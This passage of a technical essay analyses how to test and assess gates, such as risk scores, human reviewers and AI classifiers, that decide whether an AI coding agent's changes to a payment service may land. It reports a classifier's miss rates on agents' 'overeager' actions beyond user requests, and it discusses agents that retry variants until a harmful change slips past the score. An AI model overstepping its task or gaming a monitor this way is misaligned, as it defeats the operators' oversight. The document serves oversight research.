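Floors can also be too broad. GitLab makes payment processing Critical, which is reasonable for a company where few changes involve payments. In a payment service, terms such as "charge" and "billing" could appear almost everywhere. If 80% of the agent's changes triggered the floor, the score couldn't affect any of them, because no level is higher than Critical. With two reviewers each, those 1,600 changes would need 3,200 reviews a day. At ten minutes a review, that is full-time work for about 67 people, and tired reviewers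 may start approving changes without reading them properly. At Vercel, the only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a human had approved.

If the company limited the floor to the code that calculates amounts and sends instructions to banks, the floor might cover 5% of changes. Having two people review each one would then take 200 reviews a day, or about four people's work. But catching any harmful change outside the narrower floor would depend on the score, so the company would have to check how many past outages began in the code it left out.

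## Testing whether the score is good enough for the level

In the payment service, the score and the reviewers together may miss at most 1 in 73 of the harmful changes that reach them. The company needs evidence that they meet this target before it uses the score to land any change. The accuracy figures that developers usually publish for a model don't provide that evidence.

### Ranking, calibration and the miss rate

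*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguishes two properties of an agent's confidence in its own work, and both apply to a risk score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks harmful changes above harmless ones. Testers measure it by pairing harmful changes with harmless ones and counting how often the harmful one scores higher. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rate of harm. If a model is well calibrated, about 1% of the changes it scores at 1% cause harm.

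A model can be well calibrated but rank changes poorly, or the reverse. If 1 in 1,000 changes is harmful, a model that gives every change a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which changes to review. Multiplying all of a good model's scores by ten would ruin the calibration and leave the ranking intact. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), reflects both calibration and ranking. It's hard to interpret when harm is rare, because the model that gives every change the same score would get a Brier score of about 0.001, very close to a perfect model's 0.

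Good ranking doesn't guarantee a low miss rate either. Suppose a model scores 97% of harmful changes above every harmless one and the other 3% below every harmless one. It correctly ranks 97% of the pairs of harmful and harmless changes, but it misses 3% of harmful changes, or 1 in 33, unless reviewers read practically everything.

*On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* by Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025) tested three models that predict whether a code change contains a defect. To calculate each model's expected calibration error, the researchers grouped predictions with similar scores and measured the gap between each group's average score and the share of its changes that were defective. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if 900 changes had an average score of 1% but 2% were defective, and 100 changes had an average score of 30% but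 10% were defective, the error would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percentage points.

| Model | Error on OpenStack changes | Error on Qt changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, a neural network | 35% | 33% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, based on a pre-trained language model | 12% | 8% |
| LApredict, a logistic regression on the number of added lines | 9% | 3% |

Developers can adjust a finished model's scores by fitting a curve to a separate set of changes with known outcomes. One such method, Platt scaling, greatly reduced the errors of the two worse models but hardly helped LApredict. Another, temperature scaling, gave mixed results.

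Even an error of 2 percentage points would be far too large for the payment company to treat the scores as probabilities. A miss rate of 1 in 73 would let 10 of the year's 730 harmful changes get past the score and the reviewers. If half of the agent's 2,000 daily changes landed unread, and reviewers caught every harmful change in the other half, the unread changes could have an average risk of at most 1 in 36,500. An error of 2 percentage points is 730 times that limit.

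Abreu and colleagues trained Meta's model on five harmless changes for each harmful one, while the test data had about 593, so its raw scores are too high. Multiplying a score's odds by 5/593 corrects for this. For example, a score of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The corrected odds are 0.0036, so the change would have roughly a 1 in 280 chance of causing an incident. The correction works only if the model was well calibrated on its training mix and the researchers left out harmless changes at random.

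A company that uses the score only to decide which changes skip review needs to know the miss rate at its chosen threshold, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

### How many harmful changes a test needs

Suppose a gate misses a share p of harmful changes, and a team tests it on n harmful changes that are independent of one another. The probability that the gate catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, the team sets this probability to 5%:

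(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, the gate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

To show that the score and the reviewers miss fewer than 1 in 73 harmful changes, the team would need to see them catch about 220 without a miss. To show that the whole chain of gates misses fewer than 1 in 7,300, the team would need to see it catch about 21,900 without a miss, which is 30 years' worth at the agent's rate of 730 harmful changes a year. Harmless changes don't count towards either number.

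If the gate misses any of the test cases, the team needs more of them.

| Misses in the test | Harmful cases needed to show 1 in 73 | Harmful cases needed to show 1 in 7,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 21,900 |
| 1 | 350 | 34,600 |
| 2 | 460 | 46,000 |
| 5 | 770 | 76,700 |

The team has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it kept adding cases until the result was good enough, a gate that didn't meet the target would have more than a 5% chance of passing. A gate also has to be much better than its target to pass reliably. A gate that missed 1 in 146 cases, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of missing at least one of 220.

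Published test sets are small by this measure. Prime Video's contained 149 harmful changes, so catching all of them would have shown only that the model missed fewer than 1 in 50. Meta's 2024 test set contained 305, so catching all of them would have shown a miss rate below 1 in 73. The best model in Meta's test missed about 35 when half of all changes were held back. The 95% interval for its miss rate is about 8% to 16%, far above the limit.

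Large companies can collect cases faster. Abreu and colleagues' training, validation and test sets together contained 2,500 harmful changes from one part of Meta over 21 months. At that rate, collecting 21,900 cases would take about 15 years.

Collecting the 220 cases for the score and the reviewers would also take 30 years, because the target of 1 in 73 applies to harmful changes that the tests and the staged rollout would fail to stop, and there are only 7.3 of those a year. The payment agent produces 220 harmful changes of all kinds in 110 days, but the team can use all of them only if it has reason to believe that the score catches subtle mistakes as often as it catches mistakes the tests can find.

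The same rule applies to a source's record of landed changes, but here n counts all its changes and p is the share that cause an incident. If a source has landed 300 changes without incident, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100. At 2,000 changes a day, that would be up to 20 incidents a day. Even with no gates, the payment agent would have a 74% chance of producing 300 harmless changes in a row. Its owner tolerates one outage in ten years, or one in 7.3 million changes.

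Even if a runbook that lands 10 changes a day causes no incidents over RADAR's 60-day period, that record can only show that fewer than 1 in 200 of its changes cause incidents. At 2,000 changes a day, the highest cap Adams and colleagues mention, it could show that fewer than 1 in 40,000 do.

### How far a clean record can go

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, explained these limits in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

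t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. Similarly, if all an observer knows about a gate is that it has caught 220 harmful changes in a row, the chance that it will catch the next 220 is about 50%.

Fixing each fault as it appears also brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. A company that retrains its score after each outage could also see diminishing returns, and retraining can introduce new mistakes.

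To claim more than testing alone can show, an observer needs good reasons for confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers gain this confidence by examining a system's design. If they are 95% confident that the system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about 10n more hours without failure. They can also make a claim for the first year only, then use that year's record to support a claim for the next year. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues proposed experiments to check the step from confidence that software has no faults to predictions that it will run without failing.

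A learned score can't easily use this shortcut, because nobody has grounds to be 95% confident that it never misses a harmful change. The shortcut is better suited to the database rule that refuses a second charge for the same order, because engineers can check the rule's few lines against a precise requirement. A modest number of tests would then support a much stronger claim.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* by Salako and Muhammad (2025) extends the method to assessors who can justify only part of their beliefs, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some value. It calculates the worst prediction consistent with those beliefs. After a failure, the prediction improves with every later success, but only up to a ceiling that depends on the original beliefs, so some targets cannot be met however many successes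 follow.

Salako and Muhammad also report that small departures from independence between tests can have a large effect. This matters for coding agents, which often repeat a mistake. If the 220 harmful cases consisted of 22 different mistakes, each repeated ten times and always scored the same way, the team would effectively have only 22 independent cases. A perfect result would then show only that the miss rate was below about 13%.

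Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They denied having set a universal numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Faster computers had made much longer tests practical, so they expected other doubts to matter more, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves.

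The payment team could use a language model to insert 21,900 faults into past changes and get its test cases in days instead of decades. The team would then have to show that the inserted faults are as hard to detect as the agent's real ones.

### Miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published results on both real and invented cases for a classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", the classifier decides whether the agent may run a command without asking the user. It doesn't decide whether code changes may land, and it doesn't examine edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later. The results therefore don't measure how well a risk score would catch harmful code changes, but they show how much a miss rate depends on the test.

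According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried something dangerous beyond the user's request. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. The real and synthetic cases involved different kinds of danger, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show how much easier synthetic cases are to catch in general.

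The real cases also show that reducing false alarms led the classifier to miss more overeager actions. Its fast first stage missed 6.6% of these actions and would have blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders everything the first one flags, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. In a study published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command while working with the agent. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Of the 1,053 commands, 800 were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by a tester, so 110 would have got past both.

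The table converts these miss rates into risk reduction factors, for which the SIL 1 band begins at 10.

| Gate | Test cases | Missed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 5.9 |
| Classifier | 1,000 synthetic cases | 5.7% | 17.5 |
| Classifier | 1,053 commands in the study | 11.0% | 9.1 |
| People | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% | 1.2 |
| Classifier and people together | The same 1,053 commands | 10.4% | 9.6 |

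The classifier is thus below the SIL 1 band on two sets of cases and inside it on the third, the synthetic set. A company that quoted only the synthetic result could claim that the classifier meets a target it may not meet in use. The study's result is close to the boundary, since the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 8 to 11. The real uncertainty would be larger if the testers saw only a few different commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many they saw.

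The human result is a problem for any scheme that counts a person's approval as strong protection. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, though, and may have cared less about the consequences. People also reject more often when the decision is larger. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The payment company should test how many harmful changes its code reviewers miss, rather than assume that the figure is 86% or zero.

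Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but it still recommends that a person review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why a percentile threshold doesn't fix the risk

A test measures the miss rate for one threshold and one mix of code changes. If the threshold is a percentile, as RADAR's is, the score at which a change qualifies can shift when the mix changes.

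Suppose half of the payment agent's 2,000 daily changes are routine clean-ups and the other half add features. If 1 in 10,000 clean-ups and 1.9 in 1,000 feature changes are harmful, there are 0.1 + 1.9 = 2 harmful changes a day. The model scores every clean-up below every feature change but can't tell which feature changes are harmful. With a threshold at the 50th percentile, reviewers read all the feature changes and none of the clean-ups.

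Then the agent starts to run out of things to clean up, and it makes 400 clean-ups and 1,600 feature changes a day. The company can recalculate the percentile or keep the old score as its threshold.

| | Original mix | New mix, percentile recalculated | New mix, old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that skip review each day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Harmful changes among them each day | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
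| Share of all harmful changes missed | 5% | 38% | 1.3% |
| Changes for people to review each day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

With the recalculated percentile, 600 feature changes also skip review, and almost twelve times as many harmful changes skip it, even though the model and the "50th percentile" setting haven't changed. Keeping the old score prevents this but gives reviewers 60% more to read.

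Setting the threshold at a percentile is useful for planning the reviewers' work. A company that needs to limit risk should instead set it at a fixed score and retest the miss rate when the mix of code changes shifts. It also needs a plan for days when more changes exceed the threshold than reviewers can handle, because the easiest response is to raise the threshold.

### Scarce, late and wrong labels

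To test a score, the team has to know which past changes were harmful. At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues began with 377 reports of incidents attributed to code changes. Because the reports had inconsistent formats, the researchers used a language model to extract the changes responsible, and experts checked the links for 2024. The researchers kept only the 149 changes with a reliable link to an incident.

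Most academic studies instead label changes automatically. They find a change that fixed a bug, then trace the repaired lines back to the change that last touched them. Abreu and colleagues consider such labels noisy and rely on Meta's experts to identify the cause of each incident. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that even this attribution can be wrong when several changes land close together, and that engineers sometimes fix a fault before anyone declares an incident.

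Small labelling errors matter a lot at the payment service's target. Suppose 11 of the 220 changes labelled harmful were innocent. A perfect model would give those 11 low scores and appear to miss 5% of harmful changes, more than three times the limit. Overlooking harmful changes when labelling is more dangerous. If the score caught all 220 known cases but missed 10 more that nobody had traced, the test would show no misses, but the true miss rate would be 10 in 230, or 4.3%.

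Using the score also changes the labels used to retrain the model. If a reviewer finds a serious fault in a high-scoring change and the author corrects it, no incident follows. A team that labels changes only by incidents would label this change harmless, and retraining would teach the model to give similar changes lower scores. Reviewers should therefore record the faults they find.

The team could also have people read a random sample of the changes that skipped review. This would work for a poor gate, but a good gate lets through so few harmful changes that reviewers would rarely find one. At the payment service's permitted rate of 1 in 36,500, they would read 36,500 changes, on average, for each harmful one. At ten minutes per change, that is more than three years of full-time work for one person.

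### Drift and agents that adapt to the score

Labels also take time to arrive, because a fault may stay hidden for weeks. *KG-Commit* (2026), which proposes a defect predictor that learns from a stream of changes, treats this delay and the shifting proportion of defective changes as basic features of the problem. It cites McIntosh and Kamei (2018), who found that the properties of bug-introducing changes shift over time.

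A model can get worse without anyone altering it. The published test of Meta's score used code changes from 2023, and agents now account for most of the growth in Meta's code. A good result on mainly human-written changes doesn't show that a score can detect agents' mistakes.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* by Lohn (2020) makes a similar criticism of image classifiers. Developers usually test a model on examples kept out of its training but drawn from the same collection. On unfamiliar images, the classifiers' performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. A gradual decline in a risk score's performance would be hard to notice, since the service might have only a few more outages each year.

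Drift also limits how much evidence a team can gather. Collecting 220 harmful changes takes the payment service at least 110 days. If the company replaced the agent's model after 60 days, more than half of the test cases would come from an agent it no longer used.

An agent can also adapt to the score. Meta shows developers a change's score, the reasons for it and steps that could lower it. Some of these steps may make the change safer, but others may only make it look more like past safe changes. An agent can try many versions quickly. If each version of a harmful change had an independent 11.5% chance of getting past the score, the chance that at least one of five would get past is 46%. Real versions would resemble one another, so the real figure would probably be lower.

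This could happen without intent to deceive. If developers choose or train an agent by how many of its changes land, they reward low scores whether or not the code is safe. The company can limit the effect by hiding the score from the agent and keeping the highest score that any version of a change receives. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by returning control to a person after three blocked commands in a row or 20 in a session. The miss rate also has to be measured on changes the agent wrote while the score was in use, because earlier changes can't show how the agent adapts to the score.

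### Conformal and selective-risk guarantees

Two statistical methods let a company choose a threshold with a guarantee attached, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated.

Conformal prediction uses the rank of a new case among earlier ones. Suppose the payment company has scores for 72 past harmful changes and reviews every change that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. If the next harmful change comes from the same mix of changes as those 72, it's equally likely to take any of the 73 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores lowest, and so skips review, is at most 1 in 73.

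This method needs only 72 cases instead of 220 because its guarantee is weaker. The 1 in 73 is an average over all the sets of 72 harmful changes that the company might have collected. For the one threshold the company gets, the chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 73 can be as high as (72/73)⁷², or 37%. With 220 cases, this chance falls to 5%, which matches the 3/n rule. The method also doesn't limit how many changes go to review. If one of the harmful changes had a very low score, almost every change would be reviewed.

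In selective prediction, the model decides only the cases it can judge with enough confidence and passes the rest to a person. This method limits a different quantity, the selective risk, which is the share of the model's own decisions that are wrong. Here, that is the share of unread changes that are harmful. A company can use past changes to find a threshold that keeps this share below a limit with, say, 95% confidence. If it tests several thresholds on the same data, it has to correct for the greater chance that one passes by luck.

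The limit must be stricter than the agent's overall rate of harmful changes. Only 1 in 1,000 of the payment agent's changes is harmful, so the company could land all of them unread and still meet a limit of 1 in 500. To show that it meets the required limit of 1 in 36,500, the company would need about 110,000 unread changes with no harmful ones among them.

Both guarantees assume that the labels are correct and that future code changes come from the same mix as past ones. Standard versions therefore don't cover a new agent model, a new kind of task or an agent that has adapted to the score. Some extensions allow for shifts in the mix, but they need either a good estimate of the shift or quick feedback about which code changes were harmful.

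The guarantees also apply to harmful changes as a whole, rather than to each type of harm. If 1% of harmful changes made the service pay out refunds incorrectly, the score could miss all of those and still meet a limit of 1 missed harmful change in 73. A team that treated each hazardous event separately, as IEC 61508 does, would test the score on refund errors alone. At 7.3 such changes a year, collecting 220 for the test would take 30 years.

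## Independent review of the levels, the model and the thresholds

Even if the payment company tests its gates thoroughly, it may have overlooked a hazardous event or set the tolerable rate too high. The people who made those choices have trouble noticing their own mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore requires a functional safety assessment, in which independent assessors judge whether the protection provides the risk reduction the company needs.

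### Who may assess

Clause 8 in Part 1 of the standard requires a company to appoint at least one assessor, who must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. The assessment covers every phase of the safety lifecycle and the tools engineers use in it, so it would include a coding agent or a risk score. An assessment must take place before the hazards are present. The assessors then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

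IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, sets the minimum independence of assessors in two tables. One covers phases 1 to 8 and 12 to 16, which include hazard analysis, allocation of levels, operation and modification. In these phases, the minimum depends on what would happen if the protection failed when needed.

| Typical consequence | Familiar design | Novel or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
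| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| C: several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The other table covers the design and construction of the protection itself, including its software. There, the minimum depends on the SIL of the strictest function in the system.

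| Level | Familiar design | Novel or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Short guides often mention only the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* states that independence depends on the highest SIL in the system. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) cites both tables but discusses independence mainly in terms of the target SIL. ABB's *Functional safety assessment* (2009) correctly explains that the required independence depends on either the consequence or the SIL, according to the lifecycle phase.

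The difference matters most when a team assigns levels. Suppose an explosion could kill several people but is so unlikely that the safety function needs only SIL 1. One independent person may assess the function's design, but at least an independent department must assess the analysis that produced SIL 1. If the SIL determined the independence required for both assessments, a team that underrated a hazard would also get a less independent review of that mistake.

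A unit of the same company can qualify as an "independent organisation" if it has separate management and resources, according to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces the IEC's answer. ABB let a colleague from outside the project team assess systems up to SIL 2, because its engineers had built similar systems before from standard, certified parts. Its central safety unit assessed SIL 3 systems.

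A company that uses a learned score to protect a service can't easily make ABB's argument, because the technology is new and nobody has standardised the design. The payment company would also have to define its own consequence categories, probably in money. If it put a $2 million outage in category C, an independent organisation would have to review its levels. One independent person could still assess the design of the score and its human reviewers, because their target is in the SIL 1 band.

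### How assessors work

IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, suggests five stages for assessments. The right-hand column applies them to the payment service.

| Stage | In a plant | At the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard analysis and safety requirements | Review the hazardous events, the expected 730 harmful changes a year and the tolerable rate |
| 2 | After the design | Review the floors, the training data and the planned threshold |
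| 3 | After installation and validation, before start-up | Review the test results before any change lands unread |
| 4 | After some experience of operation | Compare outages and missed changes with the original estimates |
| 5 | After a modification, or before decommissioning | Review a retrained score or a replacement agent |

Lundteigen describes stages 3 and 4 as mandatory. Stages 1 and 2 are optional, but a design error costs more to correct if nobody finds it until stage 3. One or two assessors typically prepare for a few days and then spend one or two days on site. They question staff and spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and training records. The payment agent would propose up to 4,000 changes during such a visit.

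The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes an audit, which checks whether people follow effective procedures, from an assessment, which judges whether the result is safe enough. If the payment company raised its threshold, an auditor would check whether the right manager had approved the increase, and an assessor would check whether the score still caught enough harmful changes.

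The Association reports that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents. Assessors commonly find that a specification omits how often the equipment will need the safety function. For the payment service, that frequency is the number of harmful changes a year.

### What remains to review when a model assigns the tier

An assessor can pick any safety function in a plant, read why it received its SIL and dispute the reasoning before anyone builds the function. The payment company's score would sort 2,000 changes a day, and most would land before anyone could examine their tiers. The assessor can still review the fixed part of the scheme this way, since people write down the hazardous events, their levels and the floors in advance. For the learned part, the assessor has to review what shapes the score and its effects, rather than individual tiers.

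| Matter for review | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Training data | Most examples are changes written by people, but an agent now writes the code |
| Incident labels | Nobody traced some outages to a change, so the model learned to treat their causes as harmless |
| Threshold | A manager raised it during a busy month and never lowered it |
| Floors | No rule covers the settings that control how long the service waits for the bank |
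| Exceptions | A script that skips the score now makes a wider range of edits than engineers approved |

At Meta, where each organisation can set its own thresholds, an assessor would need to examine them one by one.

An assessor can rerun the model on any past change, alter one line to see how the score changes, or count how many harmful changes a different threshold would have let through. These checks are not possible on a human reviewer's past decision. But the score comes without a written argument that a colleague could challenge, and people may learn that a tier was wrong only after an outage.

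Validating a model once arguably gives a more consistent review than checking thousands of human judgements. In the comparison by Malm and colleagues, people's answers for the same machine hazard often ranged from no SIL to SIL 3, whereas a fixed model can give the same change the same score every time.

Consistent scores can still be wrong, and consistency makes some errors worse. Suppose an agent repeats one faulty edit in 200 places. If 200 reviewers each checked one copy, with an independent 10% chance of missing the fault, about 20 copies would get through, but the other 180 or so reviewers would report it. A model with the same average miss rate might treat all 200 copies alike. It would then have a 90% chance of catching every copy and a 10% chance of missing every copy, in which case nobody would report the fault. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real reviewers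 also miss some of the same faults.

The reply also depends on the validation having been good. An assessor could test the tiers by giving 300 randomly chosen low-scoring changes to engineers who haven't seen the scores. At ten minutes each, this would take 50 hours. If the engineers wouldn't raise the tier of any change, then probably fewer than 1% of low-scoring changes belong in a higher tier by their standards. Giving each change to two engineers would also show how often they disagree. The sample couldn't show that the score meets its miss rate, because it would contain few or no harmful changes.

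### Model validation in banking

Banks have reviewed statistical models in this way for years, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other banking regulators and expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

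The text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge". Objective experts should examine a model critically throughout its life, and they need enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. Their validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. For a risk score, they might ask why Meta's regression associated additional reviewers with higher risk.
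- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's estimates with what happened later.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works as products, customers and data change.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code or the training data. The same applies to a software company that rents a risk score or an AI reviewer.

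Banking guidance therefore offers little support for validating a model only once. The Federal Reserve also holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, and it sets no minimum such as a separate department. A company could follow the guidance with a reviewer less independent than clause 8 of IEC 61508 requires.

The current guidance also has little binding force. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance doesn't cover a coding agent, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. A logistic regression that scores code changes would fit its definition of a model, but fixed floors wouldn't, because the definition leaves out deterministic rules. It is unclear whether the guidance covers a score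 like Meta's, which comes from a language model but is only a number. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

Banks can also learn from outcomes faster. If a bank made 10,000 loans a year and 2% of the borrowers defaulted, it would have 200 defaults a year to compare with its model's estimates. The payment service would need decades to collect 200 examples of the harmful changes that its score and reviewers have to catch.

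### Independent reviewers don't make the gates independent

Clause 8 deals with the independence of people. Whether the gates fail independently is a separate question, and calculating the failure rate of a chain of gates depends on the answer. An outside assessor can approve three gates that all have the same blind spot, while one engineer working alone could design and review three very different gates that rarely fail together.

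Suppose three gates (automated tests, a risk score and an AI reviewer) each miss 10% of harmful changes. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a tenth of each gate's misses have a common cause, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood, that makes all three miss the same changes. These shared misses alone let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of harmful changes, or 1 in 100.

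The total is slightly higher, because the gates can also miss a change for separate reasons. If c is the share of harmful changes that the common cause gets past every gate, and q is each gate's miss rate for the rest, then n gates together miss:

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Here c is 0.01. Each gate still misses 10% overall, so q is (0.1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or about 0.091. Three gates together miss 1.07%, or 1 in 93.

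Reliability engineers call the fraction of a component's failures that are shared the beta factor. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), the expected beta factor under IEC 61508 is roughly 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics of diverse designs. The table applies several values to the payment service's 730 harmful changes a year.

| Share of each gate's misses that all three share | Missed by all three gates | Outages a year |
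|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 673 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1 in 170 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 7.8 |

In the 10% case, adding a fourth gate with the same weakness would only reduce the outages from 7.8 a year to about 7.35, and no number of such gates could bring them below 7.3. An independent fourth gate that missed 10% would cut them to 0.8.

The company can look for shared misses by running every gate on every test case, even after one gate has already stopped the change. If three gates were independent and each missed 10% of harmful changes, the chance that three or more of 220 harmful changes would get past all three gates is less than 1%. Three such cases would be strong evidence of a common cause. Finding none would prove little, because even if all three gates shared a tenth of their misses, the company should expect only about two such cases.

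### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A chain like this is most doubtful when language models both write and review the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share training data and blind spots, so together they miss nearly as much as either would alone. It adds that a reviewer without a written specification can check only whether the code is internally consistent.

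Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the related question of whether models make the same mistakes when writing code. They collected programs written by twelve models for 224 problems in five programming languages, and counted how often two programs failed the same tests. The programs shared far more failures than they would have if they had failed independently. For example, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests independently would share one failure on average.

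The researchers also simulated majority votes, in which a group of programs gives the right answer if most of its members do. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain they would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. The problems came from programming contests, whose specifications are unusually precise. In ordinary software, unclear requirements could be another cause of shared mistakes.

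Models that judge answers show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models gave a wrong answer together on 5.1% of items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For n judges with correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

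With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, this panel's nine votes are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate a beta factor of up to 46% from this panel. With that value, the three gates in the payment example would together miss 1 in 22 harmful changes, causing about 34 outages a year. This is a pessimistic reading, because the same correlation could arise even if there were no changes that every model is certain to miss. The judges also weren't reviewing code changes.

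Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

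Song's results don't clearly support the advice about specifications. Reviewers that didn't see the original request did slightly better with two weaker models and about the same with the strongest, but Song didn't test whether the differences were due to chance.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 problems, then had each model review both sets without running the code.

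| Writer | Programs that failed | Fixed by Claude | Fixed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 |
| Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Claude was the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's programs. On Claude's programs, each reviewer fixed three of the ten failures, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs while Claude broke only 3, so significantly fewer programs passed after GPT-5.5's review. Ten failures is a small sample, but the reviewers plausibly fixed so few because a strong writer catches its own easy mistakes and leaves the ones that any model finds hard. If so, a reviewer's miss rate on mixed faults would understate how often it misses the faults that remain in a good agent's code.

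A company should therefore prefer a review model from another developer, provided it is at least as capable, but shouldn't multiply the two models' miss rates as if their errors were independent. A check that uses no language model removes more of the common cause of failure. For example, the payment database blocks a second charge for the same order whether or not any model understands the code, although the programmer who wrote that rule could still have misunderstood what counts as the same order.

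### Grading the independence of an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales, taking both kinds of independence into account.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
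| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before recording it |
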